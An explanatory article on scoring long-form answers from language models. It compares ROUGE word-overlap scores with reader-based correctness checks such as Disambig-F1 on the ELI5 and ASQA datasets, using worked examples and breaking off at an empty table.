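# Evaluating long-form answers from language models: why n-gram overlap and reader-based correctness checks can disagree

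## Long-form answers and two ways of scoring them

Long-form question answering is the task of answering a question with one or more paragraphs of text. A long-form answer explains something or shows how several facts relate, whereas a short answer is a name, a date or a phrase. Chatbots built on language models usually give long-form answers. Developers need to know whether one system writes better answers than another, and the obvious method, having people read them, is slow and expensive. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to compare pairs of answers. Each comparison took 15 to 30 minutes, and 260 judgments cost $845.

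Automatic scores are a cheaper substitute for human grading. Some count the words that a model's answer (the candidate) shares with one written by a person (the reference). Others give the candidate to a second model and check whether that model can find the right facts in it. The two kinds of score often rank the same answers differently, largely because of what long answers are like.

Researchers have not settled which questions call for a long-form answer. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, reviewed six earlier definitions and found them inconsistent. They define a long-form question as one that expresses a single information need and takes several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description to answer. They did not use length as the only criterion, because one question can have correct answers of very different lengths. Their five annotators agreed only moderately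 about which prompts qualified, with agreement of 0.65 in the first round and 0.55 in a harder second round, where 1 is perfect agreement.

For scoring, it is better to define a long-form answer more loosely, as any answer of one or more paragraphs, whatever the form of the question. This includes answers to "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?", which appears to need only one name. France had two rulers that year because of a revolution, so a good answer has to mention both and explain the change.

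### Why a paragraph is hard to mark

Marking a short answer is almost mechanical. In a typical procedure, which *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) used for short answers, a program puts the model's answer and the correct one into lower case, strips out articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the two strings are identical. If a person or thing has several names, the dataset can list them all, as *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) does with "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan".

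Matching an answer against a short list of acceptable variants doesn't work for paragraphs, because a good paragraph can be written in too many ways to list. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) gives "What causes traffic?" as an example of a question with many plausible answers. One writer might describe how a single driver's braking spreads backwards along a motorway, and another might compare the road to a pipe with too much water in it. Both answers could be excellent and share hardly any phrases.

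A paragraph can also be right in part. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) includes an answer from T5, a language model of the time, to the question of who won the mayor's race in St. Petersburg, Florida. In the answer, Rick Kriseman wins in 2016, a year in which the city held no such election, and Rick Baker wins in 2017. Then comes the correct statement that Kriseman beat Baker in 2017, with 51.62% of the vote. Bill Foster, who won in 2009, is not mentioned. Marking the whole passage "right" or "wrong" would not make sense, because it contains an invented event, a contradiction, a precise and correct fact, and an omission.

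Omissions can be hard to notice, too. Xu and colleagues had a biology specialist compare two answers to the question of why people go bald on top of the head and not at the sides. The specialist preferred the answer that gave two causes, hormones and environment, to the one that gave a single theory, but pointed out that both had missed a third major cause, genetics. Someone without the training would probably not have noticed. The volunteers who judged answers for Krishna and colleagues found the work hardest when part of an answer was correct and the rest repeated or contradicted it.

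### ELI5 and ASQA

Two datasets shaped the way researchers think about this problem, and they are very different.

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) contains about 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask for explanations that a small child could follow. Each question, and at least one of its answers, had at least two more upvotes than downvotes. Nearly half of the questions contain "why" and about a quarter contain "how", such as one asking how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The original release used the answer with the most votes as the single reference, although 63% of the questions had at least one other answer that passed the threshold, and Fan and colleagues described each answer as one of several valid ones. Petroni and colleagues later included ELI5 in their benchmark, listing several equally valid answers per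 question, with 1,507 questions for development and 600 for testing. Krishna and colleagues counted an average of 12 reference answers per question in that version.

Having twelve references helps with the problem of many good texts, but Reddit voters chose them, and votes don't guarantee a good answer. Fan and colleagues read 500 of the top-voted answers and judged that 94.5% fully addressed the question. The twelve are also not independent. Krishna and colleagues point out that someone who answers on Reddit can see earlier answers and may deliberately take a different angle. They also found that at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so a system could do well on ELI5 partly by recalling answers from training.

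ASQA starts from short factual questions. Min and colleagues took questions that people had typed into Google and asked workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. More than half of the questions were ambiguous. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has one answer for the London premiere (4 November 2001) and another for the general release (16 November 2001). For each reading, the workers changed the question as little as possible so that it allowed only one answer, and paired this disambiguated question with its short answer. In the sample Min and colleagues analysed, the most common cause of ambiguity was an unclear reference to an event, as with the film. Other causes included people who share a name and answers that change with time.

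Stelmakh and colleagues then had trained writers turn those lists into prose. From 7,207 questions that at least one worker had marked as ambiguous, they dropped 417 with more than six readings, because so many would not fit into a coherent paragraph, and another 474 where the writers doubted the list. That left 6,316: 4,353 for training, 948 for development and 1,015 for testing. The instructions set four criteria for a good answer:

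- it contains all the short answers, in an appropriate context;
- it makes clear why the question has several answers and how they relate;
- it reads fluently;
- it rests on a source, in this case Wikipedia.

| | ELI5 | ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | about 272,000 | 6,316 |
| Typical question | "How do jellyfish function without brains?" | "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" |
| Who wrote the references | Reddit users | trained, paid writers |
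| References per question | about 12 in the KILT version | 2 for development and test, 1 for training |
| Average reference length | 103 words | 65 words |
| List of required facts | none | 2 to 6 short answers per question |
| Word overlap between two human answers (0 to 100) | 16.9 | 49.6 |

(The lengths are the development-set figures of Stelmakh and colleagues. Fan and colleagues, counting over their own release, put the average ELI5 answer at 131 words.)

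The last row, which matters most for scoring, shows how much wording two human answers to the same question share, as measured by Stelmakh and colleagues. Two ASQA answers overlap about three times as much as two ELI5 answers from Reddit. Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap is an artefact of both ASQA writers working from the same list of facts. Still, an ASQA reference gives a fair idea of what another good answer would look like, more so than an ELI5 reference, which is one person's attempt.

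The lists of facts also have faults. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, re-examined the AmbigQA questions underlying ASQA and found that some are not ambiguous. For example, "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" is one question in two parts, but it was split into two readings. In other cases, plausible readings were missing, several rewrites led to the same answer, or the answer was false. They built a corrected set of 100 questions for their tests. It shows the kinds of error but not how common they are in ASQA, whose writers had already removed some doubtful cases. A system gets no credit for a correct answer that the annotators did not list.

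Both datasets remain in use. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026), a study of how search systems should choose passages for a model to read, reports tests on both. For ELI5, it replaces whole reference answers with a list of claims that a good answer should support.

### Resemblance, correctness and F1

A long-form answer can be scored on how closely it resembles a good answer and on whether it contains the right facts. *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (Amplayo, Webster and colleagues, 2022) measures the two separately. It uses ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and word sequences two texts share, to measure resemblance. To check correctness, it uses a reader, a model that receives the candidate answer and a disambiguated question and returns the short answer it finds in that candidate.

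The choice of method depends partly on what data exist. Similarity to a reference answer can be measured for any question that has one, including those in ELI5. The reader-based check also needs a list of precise questions with known short answers, and Xu and colleagues note that many questions have no such list. ASQA has both reference answers and these lists, so most of the careful comparisons between the two methods use it.

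Both approaches use three standard quantities. Suppose someone asks which colours are on the French flag. The correct answer is blue, white and red, and a candidate answer lists blue, white, green and yellow.

Precision is the share of the candidate's items that are correct. Two of its four are, so precision is 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of the correct items that the candidate includes. It has two of the three, so recall is 2/3, or about 0.67. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a single number, their harmonic mean:

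$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times P \times R}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.67}{0.50 + 0.67} \approx 0.57$$

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. A candidate that listed a hundred colours, including the right three, would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.03. An ordinary average would give it about 0.52, nearly as much as the sensible answer would get, whereas its F1 is 0.06.

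Papers often multiply these figures by 100. Min and colleagues used F1 in this form to measure agreement between their workers, treating one worker's list of answers as the candidate and another's as the correct set, and got 60.8. Agreement between workers and researchers was 89.0 on a sample of 50 lists that another worker had reviewed. So people mostly agree about which answers are valid, but two people searching separately tend to produce different lists.

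The items in these formulas can be colours, single words, runs of words or whole facts. F1 measures resemblance when the items are words, but comes much closer to measuring correctness when they are facts.

### The running example

Every calculation below uses one question from ASQA: "When was the first car made in America?" The question has two short answers, 1871 for the first carriage-sized automobile and 1893 for the first gasoline-powered car. ASQA's reference answer is a full paragraph, which Amplayo and colleagues reprint. The reference here is a single sentence, to keep the arithmetic easy, and the three candidate answers are constructed to match. A hyphenated word counts as one word.

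| | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The first carriage-sized automobile in America was built in 1871, and the first gasoline-powered car was built in 1893. | 19 |
| Candidate A | The first carriage-sized automobile in America was built in 1885, and the first gasoline-powered car was built in 1908. | 19 |
| Candidate B | Two dates are usually given. A steam carriage ran in Wisconsin in 1871; petrol cars followed when the Duryea brothers finished theirs in 1893. | 24 |
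| Candidate C | The first carriage-sized automobile in America was built in 1871, and the first gasoline-powered car was built in 1893. The earlier machine ran on steam, and an inventor named Carhart built it in Racine, Wisconsin. The later one was called the Duryea Motor Wagon. Studebaker, another early American car maker, began selling electric vehicles in 1902 and gasoline vehicles in 1904. | 61 |

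Candidate A copies the reference except for its two dates, which are both wrong. Candidate B gets both dates right but shares almost none of the reference's wording, even using "petrol" for "gasoline". Candidate C repeats the reference word for word and adds 42 words of true background, which brings it close to the length of a typical ASQA answer. A reader who knew the history would reject A and accept B and C, though they might object that the question didn't ask about Studebaker.

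## How ROUGE scores a long answer

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004, at a workshop on automatic summarisation in Barcelona. The program grades a machine's summary of a document by comparing it with summaries that people have written. Lin's basic score was recall, the share of the human summary's words, or short runs of words, that also appear in the machine's. A system can inflate its recall by writing more, but the summaries of that time had to be short. One widely used task from 2004 allowed only 75 characters.

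Researchers borrowed ROUGE from summarisation because a paragraph that answers a question resembles a summary, and datasets such as ELI5 came with human text to compare against. However, a document limits what a good summary of it can contain, whereas an answer to an open question can draw on anything and run to any length. Work on long answers therefore usually reports the F1 version, in which surplus words lower the precision. ROUGE also remains common in summarisation. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of human summaries affects scores, found it in 79% of recent summarisation papers from three conference series.

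### Counting shared words

A ROUGE program starts by splitting each text into tokens, which here are simply words and numbers. Call the number of tokens in the candidate $m$ and the number in the reference $n$. ROUGE-1 counts the single tokens that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring tokens. In general, ROUGE-N counts shared runs of $N$ tokens. Each run $g$ counts only as often as it appears in both texts, so a candidate that repeats "the" fifty times gets two matches from a reference that contains it twice:

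$$M_N = \sum_g \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{candidate}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)\big)$$

A text of $m$ tokens contains $m-N+1$ runs of length $N$. Precision is $M_N$ divided by that number, recall is $M_N$ divided by the equivalent number for the reference, and F1 works out as

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{2M_N}{(m-N+1)+(n-N+1)}$$

ROUGE-L, the usual choice for long answers, has no fixed run length. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of tokens that appear in both texts in the same order, with any number of other words in between. If that list has $L$ tokens, precision is $L/m$, recall is $L/n$, and

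$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times \frac{L}{m} \times \frac{L}{n}}{\frac{L}{m} + \frac{L}{n}} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The documentation for Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, a package that reproduces the results of Lin's original program, includes two sentences that show how ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L differ: "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and "The quick brown dog jumps on the log". They have nine and eight tokens and share six (the, quick, brown, dog, jumps, the), so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 6 / (9 + 8) = 0.71. But "dog" comes after "jumps" in the first sentence and before it in the second, so only five tokens match in order, and ROUGE-L is 2 × 5 / (9 + 8) = 0.59.

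To find $L$, the program fills in a grid with a row for each reference token and a column for each candidate token. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds the length of the longest common subsequence of the reference's first $i$ tokens and the candidate's first $j$. If tokens $i$ and $j$ match, the program adds one to the value diagonally up and to the left. If they differ, it copies the larger of the values above and to the left. The last cell holds $L$. Comparing two paragraphs takes a few thousand simple steps, so scoring a whole dataset takes very little compute.

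The same arithmetic applies to the three answers about the first American car, but the reference now has 21 tokens instead of the 19 words counted earlier. Google's package replaces punctuation with spaces, so "carriage-sized" and "gasoline-powered" count as two tokens each.

| | Tokens ($m$) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | $L$ | ROUGE-L | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 21 | 0.905 | 0.850 | 19 | 0.905 | both wrong |
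| Candidate B | 24 | 0.311 | 0.093 | 7 | 0.311 | both right |
| Candidate C | 63 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 21 | 0.500 | both right |

Candidate A matches the reference except for the two dates. The dates are the whole content of the answer, but they are only two of its 21 tokens, so getting both wrong lowers the score by less than a tenth. Candidate B matches the reference on seven tokens, in order: "carriage", "in", "in", "1871", "the", "in" and "1893". Four of the seven are "in" or "the". Candidate C contains the entire reference, so its recall is perfect, but only 21 of its 63 tokens match, so its precision is one third.

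### Settings that change the number

Two papers can compute ROUGE-L slightly differently, because the program has options. Nearly everyone lowercases both texts, so that "The" matches "the". Many also turn on stemming, which strips plurals and endings such as "-ing" and "-ment". With stemming, "cars" in Candidate B matches "car" in the reference, which raises B's ROUGE-1 from 0.311 to 0.356 but leaves its ROUGE-L unchanged. In the reference "car" comes after the second "the", and in Candidate B "cars" comes before the only "the", so an ordered list of matching words can include "car" or "the" but not both. Stemming doesn't match "petrol" with "gasoline", which mean the same thing but have different stems.

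Lin's program could also skip about 600 common words. Google left that option out, partly because the old list had no clear licence and partly because it contained unsuitable entries, such as numbers and the names of days and months, which are often the answers to ASQA questions. Google's version therefore gives a common word like "the" the same weight as a year like "1871".

A larger difference comes from a variant of ROUGE-L that the package labels rougeLsum. Suppose a fourth answer gives the reference's two facts in the opposite order: "The first gasoline-powered car was built in 1893. The first carriage-sized automobile in America was built in 1871." This is as good an answer as the reference. Ordinary ROUGE-L requires matches to be in the same order, so it can match only the 11 tokens of one sentence, and the score is 22/41, or 0.54. ROUGE-Lsum compares each reference sentence with each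 candidate sentence separately and pools the matched reference tokens. The two candidate sentences cover 20 of the reference's 21 tokens, all but "and", so the score is 40/41, or 0.98. If line breaks don't separate the sentences, ROUGE-Lsum treats each text as one long sentence and gives the ordinary score. Stelmakh and colleagues used ROUGE-Lsum for ASQA, with lower case and stemming, and called the result ROUGE-L.

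The last option is how to combine scores when a question has several references. A program can score the candidate against each reference and report the average or the maximum. For ASQA, Stelmakh and colleagues take the higher of the scores against their two references, and the KILT version of ELI5 uses the highest over about twelve. Adding a reference can never lower a maximum, so a candidate has more chances to score high on this version of ELI5 than on ASQA.

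ROUGE rankings can change with the choice of references. *References Matter* tested this on three summarisation datasets with between 4 and 11 human summaries per document. It ranked a set of summarisation systems by their scores against randomly drawn references, and repeated the draw 100 times. With one reference per document, which is what most summarisation datasets have, the ROUGE rankings from different draws agreed only weakly or moderately, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. Two equally good sets of human summaries would often have put different systems first. Scores that use a trained model to compare meaning gave more stable rankings. I expect the same problem with ELI5, where two people's answers share even less wording than two people's summaries do.

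### What counts as a high score

A ROUGE-L of 30 out of 100 can be about what a person would get. In *References Matter*, human summaries scored against the other human summaries of the same document averaged between 25 and 29, because two people can summarize a document well in different words.

The human score depends heavily on the dataset. It is 49.6 for ASQA and 16.9 for ELI5. Stelmakh and colleagues also had people answer 200 of the ASQA questions without the shared list of facts, from the ambiguous question alone, and those answers scored 45.8 against the references. That suggests the list inflates ASQA's score only modestly, although the program compared these answers with the better of two references and the other human answers with only one.

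Even on ELI5 alone, the human ROUGE score depends on how it is calculated. The 16.9 is an average over pairs of answers. Krishna and colleagues also took the longest human answer to each question, scored it against all the others and kept the maximum, which gave 21.2. Using the two most similar human answers to each question gave 26.2. A system that scored 24 would beat people by the first two measures and fall short of them by the third.

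### The ELI5 experiments

In 2021 Krishna and colleagues built a system that came top of KILT's public leaderboard for ELI5, which ranked entries by a score combining ROUGE-L with the accuracy of their document search. For each question a search component, the retriever, fetched seven Wikipedia paragraphs, and a language model pretrained on old books wrote an answer from them. They then examined how well their high ROUGE-L reflected the quality of the answers.

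They did this by scoring texts that could not be good answers. One was a random answer from the training set, written in the style of a Reddit explanation but on the wrong subject. Another was the question copied five times. They compared these with human answers and with two existing systems that also searched for documents before writing, RAG and BART + DPR.

| Text scored as the answer | ROUGE-L, validation | ROUGE-L, test |
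|---|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| Random answer from the training set | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | – |
| System of Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Best match between two human answers | 26.2 | – |
| Best existing answer to a similar training question | 28.5 | – |

(KILT keeps the test answers hidden, so the human rows have validation scores only.)

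On the validation questions, repeating the question beat both existing systems. On the test questions, it beat RAG and came within half a point of BART + DPR. This might mean only that the two systems wrote bad answers, but a comparison with human answers gives stronger evidence against ROUGE. Krishna and colleagues' system scored 3.2 points higher than the longest human answer, so they showed volunteers both answers in random order and asked which answered the question better. Over 203 judgments, the volunteers chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with 18% ties. When asked which answer was more factually correct and sensible, they chose the human answer 76% of the time and the system's 2%. In interviews afterwards, volunteers said that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one of them eventually wandered off the subject.

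Comparing 21.2 with 24.4 is slightly unfair to the longest human answers. Each is by definition at least as long as every reference it is compared with, which lowers its precision, and it has one fewer reference to match because it can't be compared with itself. But the volunteers liked those long answers, so the unfairness is itself a fault in the score.

Individual scores can be odd. For one question about shielding electronics, the human answer, which explained grounding and how to seal a metal container, scored 18.6, while a random training answer about fast and slow lanes on the internet scored 19.4. The highest score, 24.8, went to a long machine-written answer that repeatedly mentioned how expensive the equipment was.

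The last row of the table shows the result of another kind of copying. For each validation question, Krishna and colleagues found the seven most similar training questions and picked, from all the answers to them, the one with the highest ROUGE-L. No real system could do this, because the choice requires knowing the references, but the result gives a sense of how much of the available score copying alone could get.

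### Swapping the documents

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether their system used the Wikipedia paragraphs it retrieved. Without retraining the system, they replaced those paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia when it generated answers. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. On the roughly 23% of questions where the retriever had found a correct page, the random paragraphs scored slightly higher, at 23.9 against 23.7.

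Here the volunteers agreed with ROUGE-L. They preferred answers written with real paragraphs in 40% of comparisons and answers written with random paragraphs in 33%, and the rest were ties. When the language model was set to write less predictably, they preferred the answers written with random paragraphs, 37% to 31%. The experiment is therefore evidence about the system and the dataset more than about the score. Krishna and colleagues attribute the result partly to repeated questions in ELI5.

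BART with no document search scored 20.6 ROUGE-L on the ELI5 test questions, above both BART + DPR and RAG, which use document search. Anyone using these leaderboard scores to decide whether document search helps would have concluded that it hurts, but the control gives little reason to trust the comparison in either direction.

### The effect of length

The system's answers averaged 187 tokens, and Krishna and colleagues suspected that this length accounted for some of its lead. They shortened every answer to its opening portion and scored it again. To separate length from content, they also repeated each shortened answer until it was as long as the original.

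| Share of the answer kept | Tokens kept | ROUGE-L, cut | ROUGE-L, cut and repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 50% | 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 100% | 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

Longer answers scored higher. Repeating text in a shortened answer recovered only a little of the score lost by cutting it, so the extra words had to be new. Surprisingly, in the top rows, the first 18 tokens of an answer, about one sentence, scored higher than RAG's complete answers, and the first 37 scored within half a point of the longest human answer.

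Length probably explains only part of the system's lead. Krishna and colleagues had no access to their rivals' answers on the leaderboard, but a similar BART model on a public demonstration page wrote about 59 words per answer. With its answers cut to 56 tokens, their own system still scored 22.2, compared with 18.5 for BART + DPR.

The formula shows when extra text raises the score. Suppose a writer adds $b$ tokens to an answer, and $a$ of them lengthen the common subsequence. The new score is $2(L+a)/(m+b+n)$, and a little algebra shows that it exceeds the old one exactly when

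$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{L}{m+n}$$

The right-hand side is half the current score. For an answer that scores 24, adding text raises the score if about one in eight of the new tokens finds a match, and words like "of" and "the" can supply most of those matches. An answer that scores 50 needs one in four. Writing more can therefore easily raise a low score, but it can also easily lower a high one. Candidate C began as a perfect copy of the reference, and adding 42 tokens with no new matches halved its score.

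This helps explain a later result that seems to contradict the ELI5 test. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 5,000 answers from seven 2023 and 2024 chatbot models, such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The questions came from three datasets: ASQA, ANTIQUE (questions users posted on Yahoo! Answers) and WikiEval (a small set of factual questions about Wikipedia pages). When they sorted the answers by length into five equal groups, ROUGE-L fell as answers got longer on all three datasets. If most of those answers were already longer than their references, further text would mainly have lowered precision. The experiments also differ in that Krishna and colleagues shortened the same answers, whereas Xian and colleagues compared long answers from some models with short answers from others, so differences in quality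 and in the questions may have affected the scores.

The effect is most extreme when the reference is a single word. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting false statements by language models, examined the common practice of marking an answer correct if its ROUGE score passes a threshold, here 0.3. One question asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the expected answer was "1813". A model replied with a correct twelve-word sentence ending in that year. Its ROUGE-L is 2 × 1 / (12 + 1), or 0.15, so it failed. Against a one-word reference, every reply of six words or more scores below 0.3, whatever it contains. *The Illusion of Progress* found that this kind of length mismatch was ROUGE's most frequent error. Long references reduce the problem but don't remove it, as Candidate C's score of 0.50 shows.

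### Is ROUGE better when references agree?

Krishna and colleagues concluded that comparing generated answers with human ones by ROUGE-L was "not a meaningful way to evaluate LFQA [long-form question answering] systems". They attributed this to the length of the answers and the huge range of acceptable ones. However, they tested only ELI5, and some other datasets have a much narrower range of acceptable answers.

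ASQA, whose references agree more closely with each other, was partly a response to these problems with ELI5. Baseline results from Stelmakh and colleagues partly support that response. Repeating the question eight times scored 15.3 on ASQA, close to the 16.9 for copying the question five times on the ELI5 test set. Human answers scored 49.4 on ASQA, but only between about 17 and 26 on ELI5. ASQA therefore leaves more room for differences between real systems to show up in their scores.

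The scores did spread out, and they rose as the model received more useful information. T5, the language model from the earlier example about the mayor's race, scored 33.5 when it answered from memory, 43.0 when it also received five Wikipedia passages, and 46.6 when it received the passages and facts that the human writers had used. On ELI5, swapping useful documents for random ones had lowered the score by 0.2 points. The experiments are not identical, since Stelmakh and colleagues trained separate versions of T5 with and without passages, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 9.5 points.

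The case for ROUGE is weaker near the top of the scale. T5 with five passages scored only 2.8 points below the people who had answered without a list of facts. But when judges compared answers to 45 questions in pairs, without knowing their source, they gave those people 74.4 out of 100 for overall impression and T5 36.7. The judges had created the dataset and the sample was small, but the difference is far too large to fit with a near tie. Xian and colleagues' results are also mixed. ROUGE-L tracked human ratings much better on WikiEval, where questions have one definite answer, than on the open-ended questions of ANTIQUE, yet it tracked them poorly on ASQA.

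Agreement between references solves only some of the problems Krishna and colleagues found. It makes the wording of a good answer more predictable, so an irrelevant text or a repeated question no longer scores like a real answer. But an answer that uses the expected wording and gets the facts wrong can still score well, and closer agreement may even make such answers harder to catch, because the expected wording scores higher. Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledged that ROUGE-L may fail to separate two fluent answers that are similar in style but give considerably different information, which is the problem with Candidate A. They added a second kind of score that checks for the facts directly.

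## How a reading-comprehension model checks correctness

If an answer contains the right facts, someone who reads it should be able to answer precise questions about the subject. Stelmakh and colleagues based their second kind of score for ASQA on this idea, using a reading-comprehension model as the reader. The method came from research on summaries.

### From summaries to long answers

APES, one of the first scores of this kind, starts from a human-written summary. A program blanks out a name in it, and a reading-comprehension model tries to fill the gap using only the machine's summary. If the model finds the right name, the machine's summary probably contains that fact. APES works poorly on summaries with few names, so Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020) designed a more general score, QAEval, in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*.

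QAEval picks out the noun phrases in the human summary, such as "several churches" in "Several churches in Baghdad have been attacked". For each phrase, a language model writes a question that the phrase answers ("What has been attacked in Baghdad?"). A reading-comprehension model tries to answer every question from the machine's summary, and a program compares its answers with the original phrases. The score is the average match over all the questions. In a sample of 20 human summaries, questions about noun phrases covered 91% of the facts that experts had marked for a manual comparison, while questions about names covered 57%.

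The errors such a score can catch depend on where its questions come from. QAEval takes them from the human summary, so it penalises omissions in the machine summary. FEQA and QAGS, two other scores from 2020, take them from the machine summary and look for the answers in the original document, so they penalise invented claims. Stelmakh and colleagues took their questions from human-written material, as QAEval does, but didn't need a model to write them because AmbigQA already supplied the disambiguated questions and their short answers.

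### How the reader finds an answer

The reader for ASQA is RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of Wikipedia passages and questions about them. Some of the questions can't be answered from the passage, so the model also learns when to return "no answer".

RoBERTa works here as an extractive reader, which means that it can only copy a run of words from the text. *PrimeQA* (2023), a software toolkit for question answering, describes its own extractive reader as a network that predicts the start and end of the answer. The model receives the question followed by the text. For each token $i$ it calculates a start score $s_i$, which is high if the answer probably begins there, and an end score $e_i$, which is high if the answer probably ends there. The program then looks for the span with the highest total:

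$$\text{score}(i,j) = s_i + e_j, \quad i \le j$$

A special token at the front of the input has its own start and end scores, and their sum is the score for "no answer". The program returns either the best span or "no answer", whichever scores higher.

Suppose the text is Candidate A and the question is when the first gasoline-powered car was built in America. With invented numbers, the span "1908" might score 6 + 7 = 13, the span "1885" might score 4 + 4 = 8, and "no answer" might score 2 + 1 = 3. The reader returns "1908", the date Candidate A states. That date is wrong, but the reader isn't given the correct date, so a separate step compares the two dates.

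An extractive reader also can't return an answer that has to be inferred. If a candidate gave 1871 for the steam carriage and added that the gasoline car came 22 years later, most people would work out 1893, but the reader couldn't return that year because it doesn't appear in the text.

RoBERTa answers questions well about the kind of text it trained on, but less well about other text. *Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* (2021) reports that RoBERTa's large version gave exactly the expected answer to 84.7% of SQuAD 2.0 questions. *Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (2022) gives the large version an average F1 of 77.6 on six datasets like those in its training and 60.3 on six others. ASQA answers resemble SQuAD passages more than many texts do, since both draw on Wikipedia, but a weak model's paragraph can be far more confused than an encyclopedia article.

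### Disambig-F1 step by step

Stelmakh and colleagues named their reader-based score Disambig-F1. A program calculates it in five steps:

1. It gives the reader the candidate as the text.
2. It puts each disambiguated question to the reader, which returns a span from the candidate or "no answer".
3. It normalises the span and the correct short answer, as in the marking of any short answer (lower case, no articles or punctuation).
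4. It calculates the F1 of the two strings, with single words as the items. "No answer" scores 0.
5. It averages these F1 values over the disambiguated questions that belong to one ambiguous question, and then averages the results over the whole dataset.

If the dataset has $N$ ambiguous questions, and question $k$ has $n_k$ disambiguated questions, the formula is

$$\text{Disambig-F1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\phi(\hat{y}_{k,i},\, y_{k,i})$$

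where $\hat{y}_{k,i}$ is the span that the reader returned, $y_{k,i}$ is the correct short answer, and $\phi$ is the word-level F1 after normalisation. Because of the inner average, every ambiguous question has the same weight, however many readings it has. Missing one fact costs half the marks on a question with two readings and a sixth of the marks on a question with six.

Stelmakh and colleagues also report a simpler score, STR-EM (string exact match), which uses no reader. A program searches the candidate for each short answer, and the score is the share it finds, again averaged within each question and then over the dataset.

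The table shows both scores for the running example, calculated as if the reader made no mistakes. The last row is a new text, the reference sentence with its two dates swapped.

| | Reader's answer for the carriage-sized automobile (assumed) | Reader's answer for the gasoline-powered car (assumed) | Disambig-F1 | STR-EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct short answer | 1871 | 1893 | | |
| Candidate A | 1885 | 1908 | 0 | 0 |
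| Candidate B | 1871 | 1893 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate C | 1871 | 1893 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference with dates swapped | 1893 | 1871 | 0 | 1 |

Both scores separate Candidate A from B and C. Only Disambig-F1 detects the swapped dates, because STR-EM checks that "1871" and "1893" appear somewhere in the text without checking what each date refers to.

The assumption about the reader favors Candidate B, which says "steam carriage" and "petrol cars" where the questions mention a carriage-sized automobile and a gasoline-powered car. The reader has to match these phrases to find the dates.

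### Partial credit

Word-level F1 gives part marks when two strings overlap. One of ASQA's questions asks when "under God" was added to the American Pledge of Allegiance, and one of the correct short answers is "June 14, 1954". If the reader returned "Flag Day, June 14, 1954", all three words of the correct answer would be among the five it returned. Precision would be 3/5 and recall 3/3, so

$$\phi = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 1}{0.6 + 1} = 0.75$$

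The reader's answer is correct, so a score of 0.75 is a little low. The penalty is larger for one-word answers. If the reader returned "in 1893" for "1893", it would score only 0.67.

A wrong answer can also earn partial credit. In T5's answer about the mayor's race, the reader might pick "Rick Baker" as the 2017 winner instead of "Rick Kriseman", and the shared first name would earn 0.50. "June 14, 1945" would score 0.67 against "June 14, 1954". Candidate A gets 0 only because its wrong answers are single years with no other words to match.

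### The right string in the wrong place

STR-EM has no partial credit and no reader to make mistakes, but it can credit a fact that the candidate doesn't state.

ASQA's "under God" question has five interpretations. June 14, 1954 correctly answers two of them, when the words were officially added and when the bill was signed. T5's answer gives a short history of the Pledge and states that the most recent change to its wording came on Flag Day, June 14, 1954. It never mentions "under God", so nobody could learn from it when those words were added. STR-EM would still match the date and score the answer 2 out of 5. A reading-comprehension model working properly would return "no answer" to all five questions.

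T5's answer about the mayor's race gets even more undeserved credit. The question has three readings, one for each of the 2017, 2013 and 2009 elections, and Kriseman won in both 2017 and 2013. T5's answer doesn't mention 2013, but it contains the name "Kriseman", so STR-EM counts both readings as answered correctly and gives a score of 0.67.

Stelmakh and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common. They scored ASQA's development questions automatically and also had people check 45 of them. For each disambiguated question, the people judged whether the long answer gave enough information to answer it correctly. One of the systems in the table, JPR, searches Wikipedia and returns the best passage as its answer, without writing any text of its own.

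| Who or what answered | Average words | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | Facts that people found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
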